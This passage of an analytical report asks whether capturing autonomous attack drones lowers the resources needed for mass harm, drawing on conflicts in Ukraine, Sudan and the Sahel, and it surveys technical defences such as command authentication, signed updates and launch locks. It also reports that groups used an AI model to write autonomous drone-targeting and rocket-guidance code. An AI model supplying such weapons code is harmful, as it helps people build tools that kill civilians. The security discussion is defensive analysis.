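The second condition, price, shows how extreme Turchin's scenario is. He assumed that a superpower would spend at most about $100 billion on such a weapon, and that each drone could kill at most one person. He rounded the world population up to 10 billion, which allows $10 per drone, and thought the true limit might be nearer $1. A group that wants to kill hundreds of people does not need drones anywhere near that cheap, so drones that fail the price condition could still cause mass harm. The third and fourth conditions matter at any scale.

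### What has changed by late 2026

Drone production has changed the most. Maas and colleagues doubted that industry could supply enough weapons for a global catastrophe, and cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the following decade. Ukraine alone bought about 18 times that total in 2024. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the forecast covered military models and Ukraine's total includes many cheap drones made from civilian parts, but the gap is so large that the objection fails anyway. Scharre's doubt about mass production is also less justified now, although governments are buying these drones to fight armies.

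Most of these weapons still need a pilot, but Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that this offers little protection. He writes that the hard part of battlefield autonomy is telling enemies from friends, which someone who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately doesn't need to do. The argument is plausible, though no public case yet shows a non-state group using autonomy in this way.

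Drone prices have fallen much less than Turchin's condition requires. Choussat puts the price of a typical small attack drone at about $500, which is also several times Aguirre's guess.

The evidence on defence is mixed. Choussat reports that three-quarters of some types of drone never reach their targets, which supports Scharre's claim that countermeasures work. But Choussat also attributes 80 percent of the casualties in Ukraine to drones, so the countermeasures are not enough. Jamming, which he calls the most important defence of the war, does not affect a drone that needs no outside signals. Nets, guns and interceptor drones still work, but they protect only places prepared in advance. Governments have started to prepare a few civilian sites. For example, the US disaster agency FEMA began a $500 million counter-drone grant programme that gave priority to places hosting the 2026 football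 World Cup. Choussat doubts that any defence could cover whole cities. On present evidence, Turchin's third condition holds for most civilian places and only partly for armies.

His fourth condition has been only partly met. The United States, Russia and Ukraine all treat drones as central to war, but none has announced a swarm meant to kill civilians on a large scale. Kallenborn thinks swarms would make a poor strategic deterrent, which would give states little reason to build one. Choussat disagrees, at least about rogue states without nuclear weapons. He argues that a swarm could threaten a whole city, which is hard to do with chemical weapons, and that it would stay where its owner sent it, unlike a disease. If he is right, the governments most likely to build such weapons may also be among the least careful about guarding them or the most willing to pass them on.

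Computers capable of running autonomous drones have so far arrived before general AI, as Turchin described. He wrote in 2018 that a computer small and efficient enough for such a drone was at least five to ten years away, and the drones at Zaporizhzhia carried one eight years later. His scenario also requires general AI to lag by several more years, which it may not. Its earlier arrival would not make drones any safer, but he included the condition because a superintelligent AI might overtake the swarms as a threat.

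None of these changes gives a terrorist group a factory, so Russell's reason for doubting that ISIS could have produced such weapons in the millions still holds. But states have increased production, and a group that captured part of a state's arsenal would not need a factory. Turchin lists hackers taking control of a robotic army among the ways a drone catastrophe could begin, and Maas and colleagues mention the remote subversion of existing fleets. Neither estimates how many people or how much skill that would take.

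## Does capture lower the resources needed?

Without such an estimate, the best test is to split the claim that capture makes mass harm easier into its premises and compare each with the record:

1. States will hold many weapons able to harm civilians at scale.
2. A small group could gain control that is usable and lasts long enough to matter.
3. Neither the owner nor local defences would stop the weapons in time.
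4. Capture would cost the group less than its other routes to the same harm.

Capture lowers the resource threshold if all four conditions are true of the same weapons. They may not be, because a warehouse can hold many weapons that a thief couldn't use, and weapons that are ready to fire usually have soldiers nearby who would notice a theft.

### Weapons that could harm civilians at scale

Ukraine and the Pentagon are buying so many drones that the numbers are hardly in dispute. A better objection to the claim that capture makes mass harm easier is that governments buy these weapons to fight armies, and some of them, such as radar-hunting munitions, are of little use against a crowd. Most attack drones also still need a pilot, so a group that stole 1,000 of them would have to find people who could fly them.

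Sudan's civil war weakens the first part of this objection, because it shows that weapons can kill many civilians without having been designed to kill crowds. Since April 2023 the army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that used to belong to the state's forces. Drones from both sides have hit hospitals, schools and markets, according to a UN inquiry described in Al-Monitor's *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (2026). In the first four months of 2026 drones killed at least 880 civilians, more than 80 percent of civilian deaths in the war in that period (UN Geneva's *Armed drones leading cause of civilian death in Sudan war* (2026)). JURIST's *Drones strike civilians in Sudan, prompting UN concern* reports that one strike in March on a market and hospital in the town of Al-Muglad killed at least 50 people.

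The need for pilots will be a weaker objection in a few years. Companies such as Auterion already sell tens of thousands of kits that automate part of a drone's flight. The first premise is therefore true of drones in general and is becoming true of autonomous ones.

### Stored weapons and weapons ready to fire

A drone in storage usually has no fuel or charged battery, no explosive and no launch crew. Armies tend to keep munitions in a separate building. Someone who steals drones from a warehouse still has to find everything else, and has to move and hide it all while the owner is searching for it.

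Recent fighting in the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara, shows how wide this gap can be. In April 2026, the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist group, and JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, attacked Kidal, a city in northern Mali. Malian and Russian troops withdrew and left behind ground-control equipment for Turkish-made military drones (Binnie's *Mali rebels capture UAV ground station in Kidal* (2026)). The station was intact, according to *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026), a paper for a Moroccan think tank. Neither account describes the rebels flying anything with it. To use it as a weapon, they would also have needed an aircraft, munitions and valid keys. The army returned to Kidal unopposed in October, five months after losing it (AllAfrica's *Malian Army Retakes Strategic City of Kidal After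 Tuareg Separatists Withdraw* (2026)).

In January 2026 fighters from the Islamic State's Sahel branch reached the hangars at the main military airfield in Niamey, Niger's capital, where the air force keeps its armed drones. They damaged several aircraft, according to Al Jazeera's *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat* (2026), but there is no report that they took any drones. They may not have wanted to, but stealing a large drone and launching it later would take vehicles, technicians and a runway, whereas a raiding party can burn an aircraft in minutes.

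Armed groups in the region loot what they can use. JNIM publishes lists of the equipment it takes from army posts. Lyammouri and Milnes found that, across dozens of raids since 2023, these lists usually include one government drone or none. They conclude that the armies fly few small drones at their forward posts, so there have been few to steal. That would change if these armies bought drones in the quantities that richer armies are buying.

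Weapons that are already armed and deployed have all of these things. The group would need only access, and if a drone destroys itself in its attack, the group would need to control it for only one flight. But deployed weapons have crews and guards, who would quickly notice that a drone had been stolen. An outsider could avoid the guards by trying a takeover instead. To cause mass harm with small drones, though, the group would need many of them at once, which probably means exploiting a shared weakness like the one that exposed the robot vacuums.

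Subversion avoids the problem of storage because the owner launches the weapons, but the owner also decides where to launch them. If an army were fighting on an evacuated front line, its subverted drones would have few civilians within reach.

The difference between storage and deployment could shrink if armies start leaving autonomous weapons armed and unattended for months, ready to launch on a remote order. For now, an insurgent army that overruns a base, or someone who already works there, could realistically gain usable control of many weapons. This is much less realistic for a small group of outsiders.

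### Whether anyone would stop them in time

An owner who discovers a takeover can change the keys or order the weapons home. Neither measure works on a drone with no receiver. If thieves have carried the weapons off, the owner knows about the loss but may not know where to look. Preventing harm then depends on the defences at the target.

Those defences have barely existed in the Sahel. Lyammouri and Milnes reviewed 245 drone incidents involving armed groups between September 2023 and July 2026, and found that defenders used dedicated counter-drone measures in only ten. Soldiers shot at drones with ordinary weapons in another 18, and confirmed hits in only five of those. Attackers' drones got through at the four bases with the most investment, and no counter-drone system seems to have engaged them. The figures probably make defence look somewhat worse than it is, because these are among the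 world's poorer armies and attacks that fail early are less likely to be recorded.

Defenders did better in the one case where they had a real air-defence system. In March 2026 the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against a base at Gao airport, in northern Mali. A Russian missile system reportedly shot down 12 of them, and satellite images from the next day showed no major damage.

In Lyammouri and Milnes's simulation, an integrated system of sensors, jammers and interceptors cut expected losses by 48 to 89 percent, depending on the kind of site. Pipelines benefited least, because equipment at a pumping station cannot protect the pipe between stations. The model depends on many assumptions, some borrowed from Ukraine, and no drone had yet directly struck a mine in the region, so its results could not be compared with such a strike. But the results suggest that the sites are exposed largely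 because they lack equipment that already exists.

Israel has some of the best air defences in the world, but its record against drones is mixed. In April 2024 Iran launched about 170 drones at Israel, and the Israeli military said that none reached Israeli territory. Those drones flew for hours across other countries, and several allied air forces helped to shoot them down. In October 2024 a single Hezbollah drone from neighbouring Lebanon reached an army base near Binyamina and killed four soldiers. Warning time seems to matter at least as much as equipment, and a weapon captured inside its owner's country might leave defenders very little of it. Their systems might also identify the weapon as friendly.

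Most civilian sites have no comparable defenses. Mines, fuel depots and ports in the Sahel have the same defensive gaps as the military bases there. Mexico has placed 165 counter-drone systems along its northern border, and American forces have used a laser to shoot down three drones linked to Mexican cartels near Texas, according to Greater Belize Media's *Drones Are Becoming Organized Crime's Weapon of Choice Across Latin America* (2026). This is a serious effort, but it does not cover the cities behind the border.

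So the third premise is mostly true for a first attack on an unprepared civilian target. It is less true for an attack on a well-defended base, and even less true for a second attack, because by then the owner knows what has happened and can ground or disable any weapons it still controls.

### Buying and converting civilian drones

Most armed groups with drones did not have to capture any, which counts against the fourth premise. ACLED, which records political violence around the world, reports in *What's driving conflict today* (2025) that by 2025, 469 non-state groups had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time that year. UNIDIR counts Myanmar, where many groups are fighting the military government, among the countries with the most drone use of this kind.

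The Islamic State was the first group to attack with drones on a large scale. In October 2016, one of its booby-trapped drones killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. During the battle for Mosul, which lasted until July 2017, the group dropped small bombs from commercially available drones. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said that about 70 of the group's drones had flown in one 24-hour period. The drones frightened and delayed the Iraqi army, but a typical attack killed a few people at most. Each drone was flown by a human pilot.

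Groups in the Sahel have since gone through the same stages faster. JNIM carried out the region's first documented drone attack by an armed group in September 2023, and has used drones in more than 100 cases over three years (The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026)). The time it takes one group to copy a capability another has adopted has fallen to as little as two months. Most attacks still involve one to three drones.

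The attack on Gao was far larger, and Lyammouri and Milnes tried to work out what resources the FLA had needed for it. Eighteen pilots flew the 25 drones. Using training data from Ukraine, the authors estimate that the pilots needed about 8,600 hours of training in total and used up about 180 practice drones, and that the whole team had around 54 people. Preparations may have begun as early as July 2024, some 20 months before the attack. The authors point out that the attack, which news reports called a swarm, would not meet the stricter official definitions, which require drones to be autonomous and communicate with each other.

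Autonomy would have made most of the 18 pilots unnecessary, but Lyammouri and Milnes think the groups are probably limited by inventory, not skill. The groups have demonstrated every advanced tactic recorded in the region but use none of them in volume, because that would require an industry or a state sponsor. If inventory is the limit, software that replaces pilots would help these groups only a little, while a captured depot full of drones would help them a great deal. This is the best evidence for the fourth premise.

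Armed-drone use has recently grown fastest in Latin America. ACLED counted one drone attack in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the country's defence ministry recorded 333 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). Across the region, ACLED has recorded about 670 armed-drone events since 2018, more than 72 percent of them between January 2025 and late August 2026 (CNN, 2026).

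Deaths from criminal groups' drone attacks have not risen as much as the fear of them. *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) records 221 armed-drone incidents by cartels and other criminal groups in Mexico between 2021 and 2025. Only 27 were fatal, and they killed 77 people, or about one for every three incidents. Criminals often want to frighten people off land or warn a rival, so this average does not show how many people such drones could kill. In Haiti, drone strikes by security forces killed at least 1,243 people between March 2025 and January 2026, according to a Human Rights Watch report cited by Greater Belize Media. But those deaths occurred over ten months of strikes, and the force had official backing.

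An attack in Homs, Syria, is an exception to this pattern. On 5 October 2023, drones carrying explosives hit a graduation ceremony at a military academy there. The health ministry counted 89 dead and 277 wounded. No group claimed responsibility, and the origin of the drones remains unclear, so the attack can't be confidently assigned to any route. It shows that a drone attack without any known autonomy can come close to mass harm when it hits a crowd in the open.

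### Drones from a state

Iran supplied military drones and expertise to Hezbollah and to the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, giving both groups a longer range than converted consumer drones offer. A Houthi attack with drones and missiles killed three people in Abu Dhabi in January 2022, and a Houthi drone killed a man in Tel Aviv in July 2024. These attacks and Hezbollah's strike on the base near Binyamina fell far short of mass harm, partly because the targets had strong air defences.

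The RSF has done much worse in a country with weak ones. In May 2025 satellite images showed 13 long-range attack drones near an RSF-held airport in Darfur, western Sudan. TimesLIVE's *Long-range 'kamikaze' drones near RSF base could worsen Sudan conflict* (2025) reported that such drones can typically fly about 2,000 kilometres, far beyond the range of anything the group was previously known to have. Nathaniel Raymond, who runs the Yale laboratory that analysed the images, said the RSF used to have rifles, camels and pickup trucks and "now they have a tier-one capability" (Arab News' *How foreign-backed drones are fueling atrocities in Sudan and prolonging conflict*).

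The evidence about the RSF's suppliers points mainly to the United Arab Emirates. The Sudan Tribune (2026) reports that a UN inquiry linked people and companies there to the RSF's arms, and that equipment in RSF areas matched systems other countries had exported to the Emirates. The Emirates has repeatedly denied arming the group (The New Arab, *Amnesty says UAE supplying Sudan paramilitaries with Chinese weapons*).

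On 4 December 2025, RSF drones hit a kindergarten and a hospital in the town of Kalogi and killed at least 114 people, 63 of them children, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect. The later of the three strikes hit paramedics moving survivors, and then the hospital itself (Associated Press, *WHO says 114 people were killed, including 63 children*, 2025). The attack is at the lower edge of mass harm as defined here. Nothing in the reports suggests that the drones selected their own targets.

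The Kalogi attack is evidence of what supplied weapons can do, but not of what small groups can do with them, because the RSF has tens of thousands of fighters and governs cities with airports. Drones in Sudan killed at least 2,670 people in 2025, including both fighters and civilians (The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026)). That figure covers strikes by both the RSF and the army.

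If a group can find a sponsor, getting weapons from one has clear advantages over capturing them. The weapons arrive in working order, often with training and spare parts, and nobody is trying to switch them off. In return, the sponsor gains influence over the group, and it can stop deliveries.

### Writing the software with AI help

A group could also try to make its own autonomous weapons by adding software to commercial drones. Until recently, that required a team of specialist programmers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a team in Russia that tried to avoid some of the programming by using Claude, the company's AI model.

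In mid-May 2026, the team began work on software for a swarm of attack drones that would coordinate with each other and attack without a human in the loop. An onboard AI model would choose among targets, including people, and give the command to detonate. Team members used Claude to write and test code, ran the code in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic banned the accounts and does not report that any drone flew with the software.

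Anthropic judged that the users were probably freelancers who mixed civilian and military work, not a Russian state body. They used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary commercial jobs. They claimed funding from the defence ministry and two state technology programmes, but Anthropic could not confirm this. It also thought they had ties to a university with a federal research centre. If the funding claim is true, they were closer to military contractors than to an independent group.

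A cell in northern Yemen used Claude instead of human software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The cell test-fired the rocket, and the test apparently failed, since its members were asking Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Claude did some of the programmers' work, but the cell still needed a working rocket and experience building one. In this and the other weapons cases in the report, the users already had expertise and hardware.

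All of this evidence comes from one company, which can see only what people do with its own product. Other groups may have made more progress with models they run on their own computers, where no provider can ban them. The models are also improving. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that a year earlier the models would not have been as good at optimising a drone or a missile's software (Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026)).

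Here too, a group is limited by its scarcest resource. AI help with software matters most to a group that has drones, explosives and a place to test them but no programmers. The Sahelian groups seem to have the opposite problem. Better software would make their small stock of drones more effective but wouldn't give them more drones.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, with drones that it had smuggled into Russia. Schneier (2025), in *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack*, compared the estimated cost of the 117 drones, about $35,000 at $300 each, with the $7 billion value of the aircraft they hit. The $7 billion figure is Ukraine's own, and American officials thought that the attack had damaged about half as many aircraft as Ukraine claimed. But even if the aircraft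 hit were worth half as much and each drone had cost ten times as much, the aircraft would still be worth thousands of times more than the drones.

The $35,000 price of the drones leaves out almost everything that made the attack possible. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that it took more than 18 months from the start of planning, and that each of the 117 drones had its own pilot. The security service has tens of thousands of staff. It had to run agents inside Russia, move the drones across a hostile border, keep the plan secret from Russian counterintelligence and get its people out. Some of the drones had a little autonomy. The service said that AI guided them along a planned route when they lost their signal, but people had chosen the targets long before.

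With fully autonomous drones, Ukraine would not have needed pilots, but it would still have needed agents, smuggling and secrecy. The same would be true of captured drones, unless they were already close to the target. A group that captures weapons at a base near a city, or subverts weapons that the owner will launch there, also avoids having to transport them. Capture could therefore save a group far more than the price of the weapons, but only if they happen to be near the target.

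Spiderweb also seems to conflict with the evidence from the Sahel, where groups appear to lack the drones themselves. This is probably because $300 is what a country with hundreds of drone manufacturers pays. A desert insurgency has to import its drones through smugglers, and loses many of them in training.

### What capture would have to cost

The table compares the four routes by what each one gives a group and what it leaves the group to find.

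| Route | What the group gains | What it must still find | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting civilian drones | Cheap machines, usually in small numbers | Explosives, pilots and time to train | Hundreds of groups; most attacks kill few people |
| Supply from a state | Finished weapons, often with training | A willing sponsor | At least 114 deaths in one operation |
| Own software with AI help | Some of the work of programmers | Drones, explosives and testing | Tests, but no confirmed attack |
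| Capture | Finished weapons, possibly many | Access; for stored weapons, also munitions and crews | The Taliban's arsenal; no known mass attack with captured autonomous weapons |

The resources needed for capture depend heavily on the chance that an attempt works. The estimates for the Gao attack give a rough standard for comparison. If all 54 people had worked full time for all 20 months, the attack would have taken 90 person-years. The real figure must be much lower, since the team presumably grew over time.

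Suppose that ten people spend six months trying to capture drones from an army, which is five person-years of work. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, each success takes 100 person-years on average, more than the FLA's approach took. If one in five succeeds, the average falls to 25 person-years, and capture may be the better choice. These odds are invented, because there is no public record of attempts from which to estimate the real ones.

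Capture has a low chance of success, but a success could bring in hundreds or thousands of weapons instead of 25, and they would be better made. A group that fails may not get another try, because a break-in at a military base or network attracts investigators in a way that buying a few drones does not. Most armed groups have so far preferred to buy drones, which is cheap and reliable.

AI may be making capture by hacking more likely to succeed. Anthropic writes that individuals and small criminal teams have used Claude to run campaigns against many victims that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. One criminal group that broke into an energy company claimed that it could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. If true, the group had taken over a fleet of chargers, but it is the only source for the claim. The victims in these cases were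 mostly businesses and government offices with systems that anyone can reach over the internet. Weapons are usually harder to reach, although American auditors found that many were badly protected once testers were inside.

The same models also reduce the resources a group needs to write software for its own drones. If AI makes both options easier, capture becomes more feasible but not necessarily the better choice.

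### Who would gain from capture

**An insider** would gain the most. Someone who already commands or maintains armed weapons has training, valid access and no need for transport, all at the state's expense. In civil aviation, for example, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his airliner in the French Alps in March 2015, killing the other 149 people on board. He had no accomplices and spent almost nothing, whereas the September 2001 hijackers needed a trained team and far more money because they had to take control from outside.

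No comparable case involving a fleet of drones is publicly known. How much harm an insider could do depends on how many weapons one person can launch without anyone else's agreement, and on what is within the weapons' range. If a single operator can command a whole fleet, an insider with that access could launch many weapons alone. All four premises can then be true at once, and the resource threshold could fall to one person. This also gives outside groups a reason to recruit or threaten an insider instead of attacking the weapons.

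**A state-backed group** has the best chance of capturing weapons from outside, but the least need to. Its sponsor may be able to supply stolen designs and knowledge of secret flaws. Anthropic describes how hackers, whom it links to Russian state espionage, stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. Subversion would require that sort of preparation. But a sponsor with such abilities can usually supply drones too, as Iran has done for Hezbollah, and that is simpler. Capture would make sense mainly if the sponsor wanted to hide its role, because an attack with another country's weapons would lead investigators to the wrong suspect. Capture would then do more to help the state avoid blame than to reduce the resources the group needs.

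**An unaided small group** is the case that public warnings usually describe, but the argument applies to it least well. A cell of ten people probably could not overrun a base, and would struggle to break into a closed military network or launch weapons it found in a warehouse. Converted civilian drones are cheaper and attract less attention. *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) cites analysts who think the jihadist movement is now too fractured to mount another operation as sophisticated as the September 2001 attacks, although they consider the threat from new technology just as dangerous. Spiderweb suggests that a large drone attack also requires the kind of organisation behind the September 2001 attacks.

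One way a small group might still benefit is by finding a shared weakness in a fleet that is armed, deployed and reachable over a network. That would satisfy the second premise without a raid, and Aguirre's worry about one person directing many weapons would apply most directly in this case. Few fleets seem to meet that description yet, but armies are now buying standard software and remote launching systems, which would produce more of them.

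The other way is to buy weapons that someone else has captured. An insurgent army that overruns a depot supplies most of the resources for the capture, and can then sell what it does not need. A small group that bought looted autonomous weapons would need money and a contact, but not hackers or an assault force. Rifles have long spread this way, but a looted autonomous weapon might not work for its buyer if the maker had built in use control, meaning features that let only authorised people operate it.

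## Technical defences against capture

Use control guards against thieves, but not against someone who sends a weapon false orders or alters its software while the owner still has it. Owners therefore need separate defences against takeover, subversion and seizure. Most of the technology already exists, because banks and phone makers need it too. The main difficulty is adapting it to a weapon that soldiers must be able to use immediately, often without a communications signal.

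### Against takeover

To authenticate a command, the sender's computer attaches a short code calculated from the command and a secret key. The weapon repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and ignores the command if the codes differ. Each command also needs a number or time stamp, because an intruder could otherwise record a genuine command and send it again later.

If each drone has its own key, losing one key compromises only that drone. Public-key cryptography gives stronger protection because the control station signs commands with a private key, and each drone holds only a public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to create them. A captured drone therefore contains nothing that would help someone command another.

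This makes the control station the most valuable thing to break into. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles on trust in autonomous weapons, points out that public keys create problems for wireless battlefield sensors, because the private key needs secure storage and new keys have to be sent safely over the air. Authentication also doesn't prevent jamming, or stop a disloyal operator whose orders are genuine.

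A drone can detect false navigation signals by comparing its satellite position with other evidence, such as motion sensors that track its turns and acceleration, or images of the ground below. If the satellite signal suddenly puts the drone ten kilometres from where the other evidence does, the drone can ignore the signal. This works best against crude spoofing. Errors in cheap motion sensors build up quickly, so the drone has to tolerate some disagreement, and a false signal that stays within that tolerance will go undetected. Images of the ground are little help over open sea or in fog.

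### Against subversion

Developers can sign updates, as a control station signs commands, so that a weapon installs only what its owner has approved. The weapon should also reject any version older than the one it has. Otherwise an intruder could reinstall an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw.

Someone with access to a depot might replace the software directly, so the weapon also needs to check its installed software. At start-up, a small program in read-only memory checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the whole system is running. If any check fails, the weapon does not start.

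A digital signature shows who approved the software, but not that the software is harmless. In 2020 investigators found that hackers had inserted malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, an American software company, before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers, including US government departments, installed the update. Start-up checks also miss changes that an intruder makes in a computer's memory while a program is running.

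Autonomous weapons are harder to secure because signature checks have to cover the model and the target data as well as the ordinary code. A developer can sign a model at the factory, but soldiers may choose routes and target areas an hour before launch. Either the weapon accepts that data unsigned, or somebody near the front has to hold a signing key that an enemy could capture. If someone corrupted the training data before the developer signed the model, the signature will still be valid.

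### Against seizure

A weapon with tamper response destroys or disables something important when someone tries to open it. Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015), a study of locks for portable anti-aircraft missiles, lists casings that need special tools to open, circuits sealed in hard resin, parts that crumble if taken apart wrongly, and software that erases itself. An autonomous weapon could respond to tampering by erasing its keys and target model. The drones that came down around Zaporizhzhia apparently did nothing like this, which is why Ukrainian experts could study their code.

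Erasing a weapon's software leaves a thief with the airframe, the motors and the explosive. These parts are much less useful to the thief than a working weapon. But armed groups in the Sahel seem to lack drones more than software, so salvaging the parts might still be worthwhile for them. A tamper response can also trigger by mistake and ruin a weapon that its owner needs.

An authorisation that expires limits how long thieves can use a weapon without opening it. The weapon works until a date stored in its protected memory, and then needs a new authorisation from its owner. A shorter period reduces the danger but requires more frequent renewals, which a surrounded unit may be unable to get. If the American-supplied aircraft in Afghanistan had needed a new code every month, the Taliban would have found them harder to fly, but so would the Afghan Air Force whenever a code arrived late.

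### Permissive action links

Designers of nuclear weapons faced the problem of capture first. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents arming or launching "until the insertion of a prescribed discrete code or combination", in the US Defense Department's definition. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, where allied soldiers handled some of them.

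Small Arms Survey describes the simplest permissive action link as two tamper-proof boxes. One is buried in the weapon. The other contains encrypted information that the weapon needs to work, and passes it on only when it receives the right code. Either box is useless alone. This is safer than a lock that only sends a yes or no, because a thief might bypass that lock and supply the "yes", but a thief who bypasses the permissive action link still lacks the information.

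American weapon designers required that a weapon always work when the proper authority orders it and never work otherwise, a rule they called "always/never". These requirements conflict, because any check that might stop a thief might also fail when a legitimate user is in a hurry. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had once set the unlock codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it cared more about a quick launch than about misuse. The Air Force has denied this, but if Blair was right, the locks gave no protection.

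Small Arms Survey knows of no case in which an unauthorised person has detonated a nuclear weapon. This is encouraging, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to the locks. Governments own thousands of nuclear weapons, which they guard heavily and expect not to use, whereas armies are buying millions of attack drones for tired soldiers who will use them within a week of getting them.

### Locks for portable missiles

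Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles are a closer comparison, because they are small, numerous and easy to steal. In the 1980s the United States gave several hundred Stinger missiles to Afghan resistance groups. It later offered $100,000 or more to buy back each one, but recovered only a few dozen. In 2002 al-Qaeda used missiles of this type to attack an Israeli airliner taking off from Mombasa, Kenya. Schroeder writes in *Global efforts to control MANPADS* that the attack focused world attention on such missiles. In 2011 rebels looted Libya's stocks, the largest in any country that did not make the missiles.

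Governments agreed in principle that the missiles should have launch controls. The G8 adopted wording to this effect in 2003, as did the OSCE, a European security body, in 2008. In 2007 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some 40 states that coordinate their arms-export controls, asked its members to put launch controls into newly designed missiles "as such technologies become available to them". It added that these should not make the missile less effective for its legal user. Schroeder wanted producer states to study feasibility and then quickly install the most promising designs. Anthony Cordesman, an American defence analyst, suggested a small chip that would disable the missile in the wrong area or after a set time.

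In 2015 Small Arms Survey found that no portable missile appeared to have a secure lock yet. Poland's Grom missile is at least a partial exception. The Polish government confirmed that each one has an individual starting code, according to The War Zone's *Poland Sold Shoulder-Fired Anti-Aircraft Missiles With Coded Locks To Prevent Unauthorized Use*. But some of the exported missiles were left on a battlefield, and Ukrainian authorities later recovered a launch tube in the Donbas that appeared to have been fired. The War Zone thought that this raised questions about how easily the codes could be bypassed.

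Reliability was one obstacle. Stinger crews train to activate the missile, track an aircraft and fire within ten seconds, and the battery provides power for only 45 seconds. A satellite receiver just out of storage may take 15 minutes to determine its location. Keeping the receiver switched on would require another battery, which someone would have to check and charge, but the missile's designers meant it to be stored for years with almost no maintenance. Small Arms Survey suggests using the satellite signal only to get the time, which takes less than a millisecond, and comparing that with an expiry date. Even this would add a part that could fail. Militants have also revived old missiles whose batteries no longer worked, so a battery that expires would not be enough by itself.

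The lock would cost less than the testing and support it required. Changes to the missile would need extensive flight testing. The army would then need secure facilities to issue and renew codes, equipment to load them, and a way to check who was requesting them. If it guarded these badly, a thief could steal the codes along with the missile.

Exports made this even harder. A government buying missiles may not want ones that work only where and when the seller allows. The seller can make the buyer independent by handing over the renewal equipment, but a thief might then get both the missiles and the equipment. If the seller keeps the equipment, the buyer has to trust the seller in a war. People in Europe raised the same worry when they began to ask whether Washington could disable their F-35s, and in March 2025 the Pentagon's F-35 office publicly denied that the fighter had a "kill switch".

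Some of these obstacles are smaller for drones. Crews already have to charge and program a drone before launch, so they could enter an authorisation code at the same time, and the drone's computer is already running. Secure chips of the kind found in phones are cheap even compared with a $500 drone. However, issuing and renewing codes for tens of thousands of drones would be expensive. Buyers of exported drones also have the same reasons to object.

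### Stop commands

A remote stop command orders a weapon to break off its attack, land or disable itself. Unlike a lock, it can limit harm after a breach. An owner who sees one drone attack the wrong target could halt the rest of the fleet.

But a stop command works only if it reaches the weapon. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes the design of secure software for uncrewed aircraft. The researchers assumed that an attacker can always jam the radio link or flood the receiver with messages, so they could not guarantee that any order would get through. They could only require the aircraft to promptly carry out the authorised orders that did arrive, and to follow a preset plan if the link failed. A drone with no receiver, like the ones at Zaporizhzhia, cannot get a stop command at all.

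Anyone able to forge the stop command could disarm a fleet in the middle of a battle. An army at war may fear this more than theft by terrorists, even though it would disable the weapons rather than capture them. The stop command should have its own key, separate from the one for attack orders, so that someone who steals an operator's credentials cannot override the owner.

A designer could make the weapon stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. Jamming would then stop a captured weapon, but it would also let an enemy stop the owner's weapons, which is what armies want autonomy to prevent. *Risks and Control Measures for Assuring the Safety*, a 2025 conference paper, recommends fail-safe mechanisms and several layers of human oversight for autonomous weapons, but an army under heavy jamming may have to choose between keeping the fail-safe and completing its mission.

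### Limits fixed before launch

A weapon without a communications link can still have limits that its crew sets before launch and that nobody can loosen in flight. These limits do not prevent capture, but they reduce the damage the weapon can do.

| Limit | What it depends on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A correct boundary and a true position | Everyone inside the area |
| Time | A clock, or the size of the battery | Harm before time runs out |
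| Number of attacks | A counter, or the amount of ammunition | Many weapons attacking once each |

An area limit is the most useful of these defences near a city because it can keep a weapon away from people altogether. It is also the easiest to defeat with false navigation signals, which can make the weapon calculate a position inside the boundary when it is flying well outside.

A time limit needs no outside signal, and it also restricts distance. Ignoring wind, a drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for half an hour cannot get more than 50 kilometres from its launch point, even if its navigation system is wrong about its position. A drone launched beside a town could still reach the town within that limit.

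A physical limit on how many attacks a weapon can make is hard to evade. The Harpy, for example, can be used only once. But the limit applies to each weapon rather than the whole fleet, so an intruder with 1,000 such weapons could still make 1,000 attacks.

Someone who alters a weapon's software before launch may also be able to alter the limits stored in it. Physical limits, such as battery capacity and the amount of ammunition on board, cannot be altered this way. To protect the limits set in software, the designer has to keep the code that enforces them out of reach of everything else on the computer and make sure that code is correct.

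### HACMS

DARPA tried to achieve this between 2012 and 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The researchers used formal verification, which means writing computer-checked mathematical proofs that software has a stated property. A proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, whereas testing can only show that a program behaved correctly on the inputs somebody tried.

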